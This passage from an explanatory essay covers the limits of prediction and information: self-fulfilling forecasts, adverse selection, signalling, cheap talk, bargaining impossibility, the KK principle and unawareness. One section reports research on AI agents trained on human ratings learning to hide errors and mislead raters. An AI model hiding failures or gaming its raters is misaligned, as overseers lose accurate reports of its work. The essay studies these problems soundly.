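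This doesn't show how much the forecasts could still improve. The average of two probabilities always scores at least as well as the average of their scores, but with disagreements of this size the guaranteed gain is only about half a point per question. If a carefully weighted combination of the teams' forecasts did much better than either team's alone, it would show that each team had useful information or skill the other lacked.

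Researchers could also hold the information fixed while changing the model. They could give several generations of AI the same news articles and ask them to predict later events that none of them saw in training. If scores kept rising, the earlier models had left information unused. If very different models all stopped improving at the same level, it would be more likely that the articles didn't contain enough information to do better, though not certain, since every model might miss the same pattern. Researchers could then give one model extra information, such as an unpublished opinion poll. A large improvement would show that missing information had limited its accuracy.

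Market prices offer another test, because anyone who reliably beats them must know something the prices don't reflect. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence because traders who lose money are less likely to talk about it. A record of all traders' bets would be much stronger evidence.

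For outcomes with many similar cases, researchers can use the data to estimate a ceiling on prediction accuracy. *As good as it gets* develops a method for doing this. A program must give identical cases the same prediction, and the method assumes that it must also give nearly identical cases similar predictions. If the outcomes of those cases differ widely, some error is unavoidable. The method could suit births, but few elections or wars are similar enough to each other for it to work.

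### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true, so a correct forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster discovered anything about the bank.

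*Leading the Herd astray* tested this by reversing the songs' apparent popularity in a music market with 12,207 participants. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that a better option can recover if enough people choose it despite its low popularity, because their choices give others a reason to choose it too.

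Forecasts can also make themselves wrong by changing what people do. Suppose an app forecasts each morning how many cars will cross a bridge that day, and some drivers avoid the bridge if the number is high. Every extra 100 cars in the forecast keeps 50 away if drivers trust the app moderately, and 150 away if they trust it a lot. In both cases, a forecast of 600 cars would turn out to be correct, but the app simply forecasts the previous day's traffic.

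| Cars crossing on day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate trust | 500 | 650 | 575 | 613 | 594 |
| High trust | 500 | 750 | 375 | 938 | 94 |

When drivers trust the app moderately, its forecasts soon become accurate. But that accuracy makes drivers trust it more, and once they react strongly enough, any small error grows from day to day. The app's designers can avoid this with a better model of how drivers react, which would let them publish 600 from the start and be right at either level of trust.

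In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one public forecast will come true if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. If their reactions change abruptly, there may be no such forecast. Suppose an app forecasts how many drivers will use a bridge. If more than 500 drivers see the forecast, and all of them use the bridge when the forecast is below 500 and avoid it otherwise, any number the app publishes will be wrong, however well its designers understand the drivers. The designers could still predict the traffic correctly if they kept the forecast secret.

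A useful forecast can turn out wrong because people act on it. If a school uses a model to find children who are likely to fail, and then helps them to pass, the model will look less accurate. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether predictions lead to better outcomes. The school could measure this by randomly choosing which at-risk children get help first and comparing their results with those of the children still waiting.

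## What can the less informed side of a deal find out?

The models in the Fragile Families Challenge sometimes failed because nobody had recorded the facts that mattered. In a deal, the other party often knows the missing fact already and may gain by hiding it. Unlike a headland that blocks a radar's view of a boat, the other party can also respond to being checked. A seller who learns that buyers check the mileage may wind it back, so a better check may help only for a while. The less informed side can still learn from what the other party chooses to do, if the same choice is harder for a dishonest party than for an honest one.

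### A market with no price

Owners of used cars know how well their cars run, and buyers don't. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that this can destroy a market in which every car should sell. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times as much.

At a price p, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p. These cars have an average quality of p/2, so on average they are worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. If buyers start by offering 1.5, the average worth of all the cars to them, and then repeatedly lower their offer to the average worth of the cars still for sale, fewer cars are for sale at each step.

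| Price | Share of cars on offer | Average quality | Average worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1.13 | 56% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.63 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The process ends with no sales, even though nobody in this market lies or miscalculates. Buyers stay away because they correctly work out what an owner's willingness to sell implies about the car, so a faster computer would not change their decision. If owners knew as little about their own cars as buyers do, every car could sell at a price between 1 and 1.5.

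The market collapses completely because some cars are nearly worthless and buyers value cars only 1.5 times as much as owners do. If buyers valued them more than twice as much, all the cars could sell. A roadworthiness test could also allow most of the cars to sell. If it excluded every car with a quality below 2/3, the average remaining car would be worth 2 to a buyer, and at that price even the owner of the best car would be willing to sell.

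Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why people over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, so those who remain cost more to insure on average. Economists call this adverse selection. In a US survey from 1956, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65, though lower incomes after retirement might also explain some of the difference.

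### How an honest seller can stand out

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences all reduce the problem. Suppose a good car has a 10% chance of needing a £1,000 repair in the next year and a lemon has a 60% chance. A one-year guarantee costs the owner of the good car £100 on average and the owner of the lemon £600. If buyers pay £300 extra for a guarantee, only owners of good cars will offer one.

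In 1973 Michael Spence gave the general condition for such signals, that they must cost less for those with more to offer. In his main example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, and each year of it costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the others 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement of between one and two years, and 1 to everyone else, only the more productive workers will study.

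Employers can learn which workers are productive by requiring a year of study, but the requirement can leave all workers worse off. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer, the others are worth 1, and three quarters of workers are productive. If nobody studies, employers can pay everyone the average, 1.75. With the requirement, productive workers earn 2 but the year of study costs them 0.5, so they end up with 1.5, and the others get 1.

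Sellers who can easily prove their quality don't need costly signals. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that buyers may then be able to infer the quality of sellers who disclose nothing. Suppose restaurants can choose whether to display a hygiene score from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. If no restaurant displayed its score, diners would expect a 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 would display theirs. Diners would then expect a 2 from the rest, so those with a 3 would display theirs too. Those with a 2 would follow for the same reason, and diners could conclude that any restaurant not displaying its score had a 1.

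The best cars leave Akerlof's market for much the same reason that the best restaurants leave the silent group. Owners of good cars can't prove that the cars are good, so they can only refuse to sell.

Unraveling requires diners to know that every restaurant has a score. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all sellers have no proof of theirs. Sellers who can prove only a quality below about 41 will stay silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have no proof. Buyers must also think about why a seller is silent. If they assume that silent sellers offer average quality, sellers with below-average goods can hide.

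### What insurers learn from a customer's choice

The less informed side can also act first. In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how insurers can screen customers by designing policies that lead them to sort themselves by risk. Suppose each customer has £20,000 and might lose £10,000 of it. The chance of a loss is 5% for low-risk customers and 20% for high-risk ones, and only the customers know which group they are in.

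An insurer could offer full cover for £2,000, the average cost of a high-risk customer, and a second policy at the low-risk rate of 5p per pound of cover. High-risk customers would want that rate too, so the insurer has to limit how much cover the second policy provides. If the value people place on money is logarithmic, a common way to represent dislike of risk, the second policy can cover only about £2,180 of the £10,000 loss. Low-risk customers get a fair rate but bear most of the loss themselves, although they would willingly pay £500 for full cover.

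Screening works only if the two groups value extra cover differently and there are enough high-risk customers. In this example, if fewer than about 6% of customers are high-risk, a single full-cover policy at an average price would attract everyone. But a rival could then draw away the low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, so no set of policies would last.

Insurers often refuse applicants outright instead of charging them more. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, gives the example of people who have had a stroke and can't buy long-term care insurance. He cites a 1995 estimate that 12–23% of 65-year-olds in the United States were ineligible for such policies. Hendren tested whether private information could explain such refusals in long-term care, disability and life insurance. In all three, people whom insurers would reject knew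 a significant amount about their own risk that insurers couldn't observe, and generally more than people who could buy a policy. Hendren found that this private information was enough to explain why insurers wouldn't sell them a policy at any price.

Researchers who study only policyholders may miss adverse selection where it is strongest, because it has left no one there insured.

Adverse selection can also be easy to miss among people who do buy. An annuity pays its owner an income for life, so customers who live long cost the seller more. Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba (2004) studied annuities in the United Kingdom. Customers who chose payments that rose over time lived longer, and those who chose a policy that could pay money to their estate died sooner. But customers who bought larger annuities did not live noticeably longer, so a researcher who looked only at the size of the policies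 would have missed the adverse selection.

### When the company knows more than the customer

Collecting more data removes an insurer's disadvantage only if the data reveals what customers privately know. Even with detailed Danish registers, the life2vec model accounted for only about 17% of the variation in who died, so people could still know a lot about their health that the records don't show.

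Data can also let the less informed side learn more than the other side knows. The neural networks that identified patients' race from X-rays detected information that radiologists could not see. An insurer with a similar program might learn about a customer's illness before the customer does. It could then turn away people who don't know they are ill, or charge them more.

Very accurate predictions would solve adverse selection but leave little to insure. If an insurer knew for certain which customers would lose £10,000, it would charge them £10,000 and the others nothing. People could protect themselves only by buying insurance before anyone made the prediction.

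Buyers often can't tell how good an AI product is, so they may end up with a lemon. In an experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants could make a series of decisions themselves or delegate them to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor and how much participants could find out about each one. Participants used the systems less when quality was hidden, and even partial disclosure could improve their decisions overall. The market was simulated, so the experiment is better evidence about how buyers react to hidden quality than about how sellers of real AI products behave.

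### When words cost nothing

Often the informed side can offer only words, without proof or a costly signal. Suppose a homeowner asks a builder how much to spend on a roof. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000. The builder knows the right amount but wants the owner to spend £10,000 more. If the owner trusted exact figures, the builder would inflate them, so the owner can't rely on them.

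In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that vaguer statements can still be believable. The builder can call the work "minor" if the right amount is below £30,000 and "major" if it is above. The owner then spends the middle of the range, £15,000 or £65,000. If the right amount is exactly £30,000, the builder would like the owner to spend £40,000, which is equally far from £15,000 and £65,000. If the right amount is lower, the builder prefers to say "minor", and if it is higher, "major", so the builder has no reason to lie.

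How much the builder can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. The table assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the amount it wants.

| Extra spending the builder wants | Most statements the owner can believe |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 3 |
| £10,000 | 2 |
| £25,000 or more | 1 |

If the owner can believe only one statement, the builder will make it whatever the roof needs, and the owner learns nothing.

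### Paying for effort nobody can see

Sometimes the hidden fact is what the other party does after the deal. Suppose a salesperson has an 80% chance of winning a contract by working hard and a 40% chance otherwise, and hard work costs the salesperson the equivalent of £100. The employer can see only whether the sale went through. A bonus of B for a sale makes hard work worthwhile if

(0.8 − 0.4) × B ≥ £100

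so B must be at least £250. But a hard-working salesperson will still miss the bonus one time in five through bad luck. If the salesperson dislikes risk, the employer has to pay extra to make up for it.

Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that an employer who pays by sales should also base pay on any other observation that adds information about effort, even a noisy one. For example, if rival firms' sales fell at the same time, the market was probably to blame. A garbled copy of the sales figures, in Blackwell's sense, adds no information about effort. Both sides must also be able to check whatever the contract depends on, or they will argue about whether the employer owes the bonus.

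A strong incentive can do harm when an employer measures only part of the job. If a salesperson must also look after existing customers and nobody checks this, a large bonus for new sales will draw effort away from those customers.

### AI raters who see part of the work

AI developers face a similar problem when they train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters may see a model's final report but not everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training rewards in that case.

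In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. Suppose a success is worth 5, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A rater who thinks both explanations for a silent log are equally likely will value it at −3, the average of 0 and −6.

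| Agent's policy | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Average rating | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide errors | 5 | −3 | 1 | −0.5 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors unless the rater is at least 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. If the rater is too suspicious, though, the agent may learn to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that if training on such ratings leads to behaviour that falls short of the best, that behaviour must make raters overestimate the agent more than the best behaviour would, or sacrifice real performance to stop them underestimating it. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

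If developers know what raters see and believe, they can allow for it when they interpret the ratings. Doing so produced the best behaviour in three of four simple test cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so even unlimited ratings could not show how the rater would value the two kinds of installation separately.

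Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a related problem with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Across three versions of the experiment, training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct. In one version, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The raters could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, so they were short of time rather than information.

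One remedy is to wait for the outcome before judging. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots. One was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model supplied the ratings. The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people.

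| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after the chat | Rating after the outcome | Decisions people regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 out of 5 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. Judging a chatbot by the outcome works because describing a television well can't change whether it has the right screen. This is harder to do when the outcome takes years to appear or nobody can simulate it accurately.

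Raters can also examine more of the work. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) removed AI models' written reasoning from a test of spotting deception because it made the task too easy for people and AI systems. This result is encouraging, but written reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is really doing. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that checking the full record can make deception unprofitable if the checker's errors are small and the expected penalty exceeds the gain.

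More information doesn't help raters who fail to act on it. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people without feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones, yet they came to trust an assistant that made false claims as much as others trusted a helpful one. AI assistance can also mislead raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items that all three raters working alone judged correctly and all three raters with AI assistance got wrong. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

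### No bargaining rule finds every good deal

Signals, menus and contracts each work under particular conditions, which raises the question of whether any set of rules always works. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher.

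Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can ensure a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The theorem applies whenever the buyer's and seller's possible values span continuous ranges that overlap. It covers haggling, sealed bids and every other procedure, because a trusted intermediary could produce the same results by asking both sides for their values and then playing their best strategies for them. Neither side would gain by lying to the intermediary, so it is enough to prove the result for procedures in which neither side gains by lying.

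If rules allow every worthwhile trade, they can keep both sides honest only by giving each side, on average, the entire gain from trade. In this example the gain averages 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero. The two sides together would need 1/3, so an outsider would have to add the other 1/6.

The best rule here is simple. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with value v does best to ask for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v does best to offer 2v/3 + 1/12. They therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55, and they don't trade, even though both could have gained.

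| Rule | Chance of a trade | Average total gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | 12.5% | 1/12 | 50% |

The best rule loses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the trades it loses are the least valuable. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a buyer and seller with private information can always get at least half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

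The theorem doesn't hold for every pair of traders. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Where the theorem does hold, unlimited computing would not help, because the theorem already assumes that both sides calculate perfectly. They miss good deals because each side correctly works out that exaggerating is in its interest.

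### What prices can and can't reveal

With many buyers and sellers, exaggeration matters less because no single trader has much effect on the price. Prices can also convey knowledge between people who never meet. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty vessel, and that no central planner could collect it all in time.

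When tin becomes scarce, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, because the higher price is enough to make them use less. They may switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek compared prices to a system of telecommunications. But a price reveals little about what caused it, and a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product to avoid tin would also want to know how long the shortage will last.

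Somebody also has to discover the facts that prices convey. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz used this to challenge economists who held that prices fully reflect all available information. If they did, traders could learn everything from prices for free, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would reveal nothing and research would become profitable again. Grossman and Stiglitz agreed with Hayek that markets matter because information is costly, and concluded that for the same reason prices can't reveal all of it.

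In their model, traders can pay c to learn something about an asset's future return. Random changes in the asset's supply also move its price, so other traders can only partly infer what the researchers know. Traders take up or abandon research until both groups do equally well, which happens when

Var(return | price) / Var(return | research) = e^(2ac)

Here Var is the variance that remains after seeing the price or doing the research, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, traders who rely on the price face about 10.5% more variance than researchers do. Halving c, the cost of research, reduces the difference to about 5%.

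In this model, the price stays just as informative when random changes in supply get larger. Larger changes make it harder to infer from the price what researchers know, so research becomes more profitable and more traders do it, which exactly cancels the effect. When research is very cheap or very precise, prices reveal nearly everything researchers know, but trading falls because people with almost the same beliefs have little reason to trade with each other.

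## Can an agent know the limits of its own view?

The buyers in Akerlof's car market know that they can't see a car's quality, so they can allow for this by offering less. Other agents are often worse off. They may be unable to tell how much an observation has taught them, or may never have considered the possibility that matters.

### Does knowing something mean knowing that you know it?

The KK principle holds that anyone who knows a fact also knows that they know it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the logician Jaakko Hintikka defended it in 1962, though only for a very strong, idealised concept of knowledge. In 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that it fails whenever observation is inexact.

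Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, sets out the argument step by step. Mr Magoo judges the height of a distant tree by eye and can't distinguish heights an inch apart. If the tree is 100 inches tall, he can't know that it isn't 99, because he could easily have made the same judgement about a 99-inch tree and been wrong. Knowledge therefore needs a margin for error. If heights come in whole inches, Magoo can know that the tree isn't a certain height only if its true height is at least two inches away. The argument then runs as follows:

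1. The tree is 100 inches tall, and Magoo knows that it isn't 0 inches tall.
2. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows about the margin for error, so he knows that if he knows the tree isn't 0 inches tall, it isn't 1 inch tall either.
4. He puts these together and so knows that the tree isn't 1 inch tall.
5. He repeats the reasoning for 1 inch, 2 inches and so on, until he knows that the tree isn't 100 inches tall.

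But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know something false, so at least one premise must be wrong. Williamson rejects the KK principle. On his view, each layer of knowledge requires another inch of margin for error. Magoo can know that the tree isn't 90 inches tall, know that he knows it, and so on for nine layers, but not ten.

### The unmarked clock

Williamson (2013) argues in *Very Improbable Knowing* that people can know something even when their own evidence makes it almost certain that they don't know it. He imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with one hand and no marks. Suppose the hand can point to any minute of the twelve hours, and the viewer can rule out only positions more than five minutes from the true one.

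| True position | What the viewer knows |
|---|---|
| 3:59 | It is between 3:54 and 4:04 |
| 4:00 | It is between 3:55 and 4:05 |
| 4:01 | It is between 3:56 and 4:06 |

If the hand is at 4:00, the viewer knows that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. At any other position, the viewer wouldn't know this, because the range of possible positions would extend past 3:55 or 4:05. But the viewer can't tell 4:00 from the ten positions around it. If all 11 are equally likely, the probability that the viewer knows the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05 is 1/11, or 9%. If the hand can point to any second, the probability is 1/601. For a margin of h positions on either side, it is 1/(2h + 1).

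A stricter definition of knowledge doesn't help, because it widens the margin and lowers the probability further. The example assumes that the viewer knows the exact size of the margin, but Williamson argues that the probability will still be no more than about a half if the viewer is unsure of the size.

### Which premise do the critics reject?

Most critics attack the margin for error, according to *Are we luminous?*, which defends it. One critic, Robert Stalnaker, treats knowledge as a flow of information, as Williamson explains in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*. Under normal conditions, an observer is in a certain state only if the clock's hand is within a certain range. An observer in that state then knows that the hand is in the range, even if a tiny movement would take it outside. The state also carries the information that the observer knows this, so the KK principle holds.

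Williamson replies that this account gives people too much knowledge of themselves. If tiny turns of the hand never changed the observer's state, a long series of them could take the hand all the way round, and the observer would learn nothing by looking. So some tiny turns must change the state, and if no part of the dial is special, all of them must. Stalnaker's account also implies that observers know which state they are in, so they would know their own states with perfect precision, and Williamson thinks nobody's introspection is that precise.

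Dutant replaces Williamson's margin with one based on Magoo's estimate, following a model by Joseph Halpern. Suppose Magoo's estimates are never off by more than an inch, and he estimates that a 100-inch tree is 99 inches tall. He then knows that the tree isn't 101 inches tall, although 101 is only an inch from the true height. This blocks the argument at step 3. In Halpern's model, the KK principle holds because Magoo always knows his own estimate exactly. Dutant points out that if Magoo can also misjudge his estimate, the principle can fail again.

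Weatherson, in *Margins and Errors*, argues that uncertainty about one's own knowledge remains even when a digital display can be read exactly. Suppose an object weighs 830 grams, and a digital scale with a 10-gram margin of error shows 832. The scale's owner can justifiably and correctly believe that the object weighs between 822 and 842 grams. But a perfect reading of 830 would not have ruled out 821, and Weatherson thinks a worse reading can't provide knowledge that a perfect one couldn't. He tentatively concludes that the range the owner knows extends on either side of the reading by the 10-gram margin plus the actual error, here 2 grams. The owner doesn't know the actual error, so the range widens with each further layer of knowing that one knows.

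| Layer of knowledge | Range in grams |
|---|---|
| The owner knows | 820 to 844 |
| The owner knows that they know | 810 to 854 |
| The owner knows that they know that they know | 800 to 864 |

The disagreement is partly about whether knowledge depends only on the reading, as in Halpern's model, or also on how accurate the reading is.

In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) had earlier criticised another premise. He accepted that a belief must be safe from error to count as knowledge, but rejected Williamson's version of this rule. He was challenging Williamson's wider claim that people can't always know their own mental states. If feeling cold is the same thing as believing that one feels cold, that belief can't be wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson grants that this probably won't save the KK principle, because people can believe they know something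 when they don't.

In a 2013 reply about the unmarked clock, Jeremy Goodman proposed models of inexact knowledge in which people don't know something if their evidence makes it very unlikely that they know it. These models must give up Williamson's assumption that moving the hand always opens up a possibility the viewer could previously rule out. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* similarly objects that Williamson's argument needs non-standard assumptions about observational error.

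Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that the margin for error applies only to what someone learns from one inexact look. On this view, Magoo can't keep applying it, because after the first round his knowledge comes from reasoning as well as from looking.

### When free information does harm

The dispute affects decisions as well as definitions. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected reward. If u is the reward, a an action and o an observation, then

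Σₒ P(o) maxₐ E[u | a, o] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(o) E[u | a, o]

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it picks one action for every case. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still take the same action every time.

The proof assumes that the agent can tell exactly which observation it has received. *Updating for Externalists* describes a simplified clock for which this isn't true. The hand can point to 12, 3, 6 or 9, and looking rules out only the position opposite the true one. Suppose all four positions are equally likely, and someone offers the viewer a bet that wins £10 if the hand is at 3 or 9 and loses £15 if it is at 12 or 6. Before looking, the viewer should refuse, because the bet loses £2.50 on average.

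| True position | Positions still possible | Confidence in "3 or 9" | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9, 12, 3 | 2/3 | Accept | −£15 |
| 3 | 12, 3, 6 | 1/3 | Refuse | £0 |
| 6 | 3, 6, 9 | 2/3 | Accept | −£15 |
| 9 | 6, 9, 12 | 1/3 | Refuse | £0 |

Looking makes the viewer accept the bet exactly when it loses. This lowers the average result from zero to −£7.50, so the viewer would do better to pay £5 not to look. Someone who knew exactly which positions they could rule out would avoid this loss. If they knew that only 9, 12 and 3 remained possible, they could work out that the hand was at 12, because no other position leaves those three open. The viewer can't do this, because for all they know the hand is at 3 and a different set of positions remains possible.

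A viewer who foresees the problem can decide, before looking, to refuse the bet whatever happens. Good's theorem fails only for someone who will act on whatever they believe afterwards. Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow have used the possibility of such failures to argue that looking before acting isn't always rational.

Information can do harm even when the KK principle holds. Suppose a ship has a leak in the bow, a leak in the stern or no leak, all equally likely. A sensor at each end reports "dry" if that end is dry and otherwise sends nothing. The captain learns from the reports that arrive but doesn't notice when one is missing. If one end leaks, the captain hears only that the other end is dry, and thinks there is a 50% chance of no leak. If there is no leak, both reports arrive and the captain is certain the ship is sound. The captain's confidence that the ship is sound therefore rises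 from 33% to at least 50% whether or not there is a leak. A captain who sails whenever that confidence is above 40% would stay in port without the sensors and always sail with them.

In 1989 the economist John Geanakoplos worked out conditions under which free information never harms an agent. The agent must never rule out the truth, the KK principle must hold, and if two sets of possibilities the agent could be left with overlap, one must contain the other. The captain fails the last condition, because "bow leak or no leak" and "stern leak or no leak" share "no leak" but neither contains the other. Engineers can remove the problem by making each sensor report "wet" as well as "dry".

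### Possibilities the agent has never considered

The captain at least has a complete list of what might be wrong, whereas the officer who mistook a power cable for a ship had never considered cables. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that standard models of knowledge can't represent this kind of ignorance.

In a standard model, there is one list of possible states, and an agent knows whatever is true in every state it can't rule out. Dekel and colleagues added three plausible assumptions about unawareness:

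- If someone is unaware of a possibility, they don't know that it is true, and they don't know that they don't know.
- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular possibility.
- If someone is unaware of a possibility, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the officer is unaware of cables. By the third assumption, the officer is also unaware of this unawareness. By the first, the officer doesn't know that they don't know about their unawareness. But by the second, it is true in every state that they don't know about it, and in a standard model people know whatever is true in every state. The officer therefore does know that they don't know about it. This is a contradiction, so nobody in a standard model can be unaware of anything.

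Economists have since built models in which the agent's list of states is shorter than the modeller's. These models can describe unawareness from outside, but they don't give the agent the missing states. An agent can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but to update it with Bayes' rule, the agent would have to estimate how likely each observation would be in that case, and it has no good way to do that.

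Without such a reserve, more data can make an agent confident of something false. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. In 100 tosses, a fair coin will often produce about 55 heads and 45 tails. The odds in favour of 75% are then 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. With 45 heads and 55 tails, the observer would be just as sure that the coin lands heads 25% of the time.

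In this example, the two false possibilities are equally far from the truth, so which one the observer believes depends on chance. More generally, Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian whose list of possibilities leaves out the truth tends to settle on whichever one predicts the data best. The observer could discover the mistake by comparing the 55 heads with the 75 that the favoured possibility predicts. Bayes' rule doesn't include that check, because it only compares the listed possibilities with each other.

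### Observers inside the world they observe

An agent is part of the world it is trying to describe, which limits what it can know. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The observer records the result of any measurement in its own state, which includes any notebook it uses. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the notebook contains the same result in both, so the observer can't tell them apart.

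Breuer's proof assumes that the observer's own state doesn't determine everything about the rest of the system. It applies whether or not the laws of nature involve chance. But it concerns complete and exact knowledge of the whole system, and doesn't make any particular fact about things outside the observer unknowable. For example, a ship's officer can measure the distance to a lighthouse without measuring the state of every atom on the ship.

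David Wolpert's 2008 work on inference devices covers prediction and memory as well as measurement. If someone asks a computer, "Will your answer to this question be no?", it will be wrong whether it answers yes or no. Wolpert also showed that two devices can't both predict each other without fail. Suppose one computer must answer "Will the other computer say yes?" while the other must answer "Will the first computer say no?" The first is right only if the two answers match, and the second only if they differ, so at least one is wrong, however powerful the computers are.

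This proof requires that people can ask each device any question, whatever they ask the other, and that the devices are always right. It doesn't rule out a device that is right 99% of the time, or one that forecasts things that don't depend on its answer, such as tomorrow's tides.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", an empirical claim that in many problems the world is far larger than the agent. The agent therefore can't observe the full state or store the best action for every state. Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because the world contains other agents whose computers improve too.

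If the hypothesis is right, an agent should keep learning throughout its life, even in a world whose rules never change. A delivery robot that can remember 1,000 streets in a city of 100,000 will do better by learning nearby streets and forgetting them as it moves on than by remembering one fixed set. But the hypothesis doesn't identify which problems are too big. Computers have stored perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. An agent in a vast world may also need only a few facts to make a good decision.

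### Do AI models notice that information is missing?

A more practical test is whether an agent recognises a question that it can't answer. If pens cost £2 each and someone asks how much Ana spent on pens, the right response is to ask how many she bought. *AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions lacked necessary details, while others rested on false premises or had no known answer.

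Larger models were hardly better at recognising such questions. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, which this training emphasises. Careful instructions made the models decline to answer more often but didn't solve the problem.

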